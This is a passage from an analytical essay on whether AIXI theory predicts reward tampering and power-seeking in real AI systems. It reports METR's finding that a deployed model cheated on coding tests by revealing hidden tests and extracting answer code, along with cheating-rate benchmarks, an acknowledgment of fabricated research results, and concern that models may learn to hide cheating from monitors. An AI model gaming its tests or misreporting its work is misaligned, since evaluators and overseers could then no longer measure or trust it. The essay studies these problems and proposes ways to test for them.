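The same comparison also weakens the case for alarm. Chess programs became superhuman at chess without acquiring AIXI's other tendencies. A dedicated chess program doesn't plan to take over the computer that records the result, because its model contains only chess positions. The shortcuts that make a program practical to run also determine what it can represent and plan for. We can't assume that a practical system has AIXI's dangers just because it has some of AIXI's skill.

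### Sorting the conclusions

Conclusions about AIXI can be sorted by what must be true for them to apply to real systems. This sorting is an inference from the arguments above, and none of the papers discussed here proves it.

| Conclusion | Kind | Does it carry over to real systems? |
|---|---|---|
| No program can solve the halting problem in every case | limit | Yes |
| An agent can't tell two hypotheses apart using data that both predict equally well | limit | Yes |
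| An agent that maximises reward will tamper with it | tendency | Only if the system meets the premises of the argument |
| An agent whose rewards are all negative will seek death | tendency | Only if the system treats death as the end of its losses |
| Superintelligence is impossible, because AIXI is uncomputable | forecast | No |
| Superintelligence is coming soon, because its ideal form is well defined | forecast | No |

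A limit that applies to every possible agent also applies to real ones. Suppose a superintelligence has to decide from a series of tosses whether a coin lands heads 50% or 51% of the time. To be right 95% of the time after a fixed number of tosses, it needs about 27,000 of them, as many as a competent statistician would. More thought can't reduce that number because it can't add information to the tosses, though the superintelligence might find other evidence, for example by examining the coin's shape.

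Such limits are reliable but rarely settle questions about risk. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the speed of light and the time physical experiments take. They warn that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

Claims about what agents tend to do need more care. One well-known claim is that agents with very different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025) examines this claim without relying on AIXI in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He models an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly chosen preferences over the possible outcomes. Suppose there are three outcomes, and one door leaves two of them open while another leaves only the remaining one. The agent's favourite outcome is behind the first door with probability 2/3,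 so we should expect the agent to choose that door. If the first door left 99 outcomes out of 100 open, the probability would be 99%.

But if each door leaves two different outcomes open, neither offers more power in this sense, and knowing that the agent likes power doesn't help to predict its choice. Tarsney proves that such ties are unavoidable. He concludes that the claim has some truth but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Even then, he says, the argument for catastrophe needs further premises, including that designers can't be confident they have removed the tendency before they deploy the agent. That premise concerns how people train and test real systems, so AIXI's mathematics can't establish it.

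We can't use the theory to forecast whether or when superintelligence will arrive. When Genewein and colleagues discuss dates, they extrapolate from hardware, spending and the efficiency of algorithms, none of which appear in AIXI's equation. They also suggest that someone may build a superintelligence before anyone has connected the theory with modern practice.

### Three conditions for reward tampering

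Reward tampering is a tendency, so it should appear only in systems that meet certain conditions. Three follow from the arguments of Ring and Orseau and of Cohen, although neither paper lists them in this form. They apply to an agent that chooses its actions by their expected reward:

- Its model must represent the process that produces its reward, including some way to interfere with it.
- Its horizon must be long enough for tampering to pay.
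- Some sequence of its actions must actually reach that process.

To illustrate the second condition, suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.9 per step, while tampering earns nothing for 100 steps and then 1 per step. Tampering gives more total reward only if the agent looks more than 1,000 steps ahead. If honest work earned 0.5 per step, a horizon of just over 200 steps would be enough. In either case, an agent with a shorter horizon would keep working honestly even if it knew exactly how to tamper.

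MC-AIXI playing Pac-Man is about as direct an approximation of AIXI as anyone has run, and it meets none of these conditions. Its context trees predict rewards from the last 96 bits of the game. They contain no hypothesis about the workstation, the part of its memory that stores the score, or the people running the experiment. It plans only four steps ahead, far too few for any elaborate plan to increase its reward. It can only move up, down, left or right, and unless the game has a serious bug, no sequence of these moves can alter how the program calculates rewards.

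Doubling the number of simulations would improve the agent's play without changing any of this. A longer horizon would not be enough by itself either, because the agent would only look further ahead in a maze. The agent in the AIXIjs simulation did meet all three conditions, because its programmer had put the shortcut within its reach.

We can also check newer systems for these three conditions. An AI agent that writes software may have learned from its training text how automated tests work. It runs commands on the computer that holds its working files, and sometimes the files used to grade it. A single task can last for hours, long enough for a shortcut to save effort. Making such an agent more useful generally means giving it a better model of the world, longer tasks and wider access, so ordinary commercial progress tends to bring these agents closer to meeting all three conditions.

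Meeting these conditions still wouldn't guarantee tampering. Alex Turner objects that a trained network may not choose its actions by their expected reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether any real system does.

### Evidence from deployed models

Some of the clearest evidence comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the nonprofit METR, which published a summary in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

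GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in METR's tests depended on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

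METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's summary, so the summary isn't fully independent, but the company had little reason to invent this finding. In documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

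This supports concern about systems that pursue a score instead of the task behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited weaknesses in how its testers graded its work, even though it is built nothing like AIXI and the testers hadn't put a shortcut in a toy world for it to find. Within a single task, it met the three conditions: it could work out how the grading functioned, the benefit came soon enough to matter, and its commands reached the relevant files.

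The cheating METR observed doesn't confirm the theory of AIXI. The model received no rewards during METR's tests, because rewards are given in training. Reading a hidden answer also differs from taking control of a reward signal, and cheating on a coding task doesn't show that a model would try to keep that control for years. The cheating has at least two possible explanations. Training may have given the model a general aim of achieving high scores, or it may have reinforced particular tricks that the model now repeats in similar situations, as Turner's view would suggest. Both explanations make cheating likely, so observing it does little to show which is right.

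IT Brew links the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which developers reward a model when an automatic check finds that it has succeeded. If a trick passes the check, training strengthens the trick. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies such cheating, told IT Brew that instructions like "Do your own work" can sometimes limit it. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts affects how often models cheat. AIXI would obey such an instruction only if it expected disobedience to reduce its reward. The effect of instructions therefore fits learned tricks somewhat better than a fixed aim, although a model that had learned that disobedience lowers its score would also obey.

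Later tests found large differences between models. In CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, compared with 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. In a separate test of 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan, rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

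Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% in that test and 11% in CheatBench, so a model's rate depends on the scenarios. But rates on the same scenarios ranged from under 1% to over 60%, which is too wide a range to explain as a simple effect of capability. This suggests that developers' choices make a large difference, and those choices have no counterpart in AIXI's equation.

A low rate of cheating is encouraging but ambiguous. Mazeika warns that training may inadvertently teach models to hide cheating from the systems that monitor them. A patient reward maximiser of the kind Cohen describes would also behave well as long as people could catch it and shut it down. His scenario is therefore hard to refute with ordinary tests, which is both a weakness of the theory and a reason for caution.

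METR's November 2026 update bears on how far current models are from that scenario. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that models keep improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check but remain weaker at those that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Taking lasting control of a reward signal would require a great deal of judgment about people and institutions. Exploiting a flawed automatic test requires much less, and it is possible in the kind of work that current models do best.

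Experiments could help show whether a model has a general aim or only a set of learned tricks. Researchers could change a test so that a familiar trick no longer raises the score, and add a way to raise it that training never rewarded. A model that pursues the score should drop the old trick and look for the new way to raise the score, while a model that has only learned tricks should tend to repeat the old one even after it stops working.
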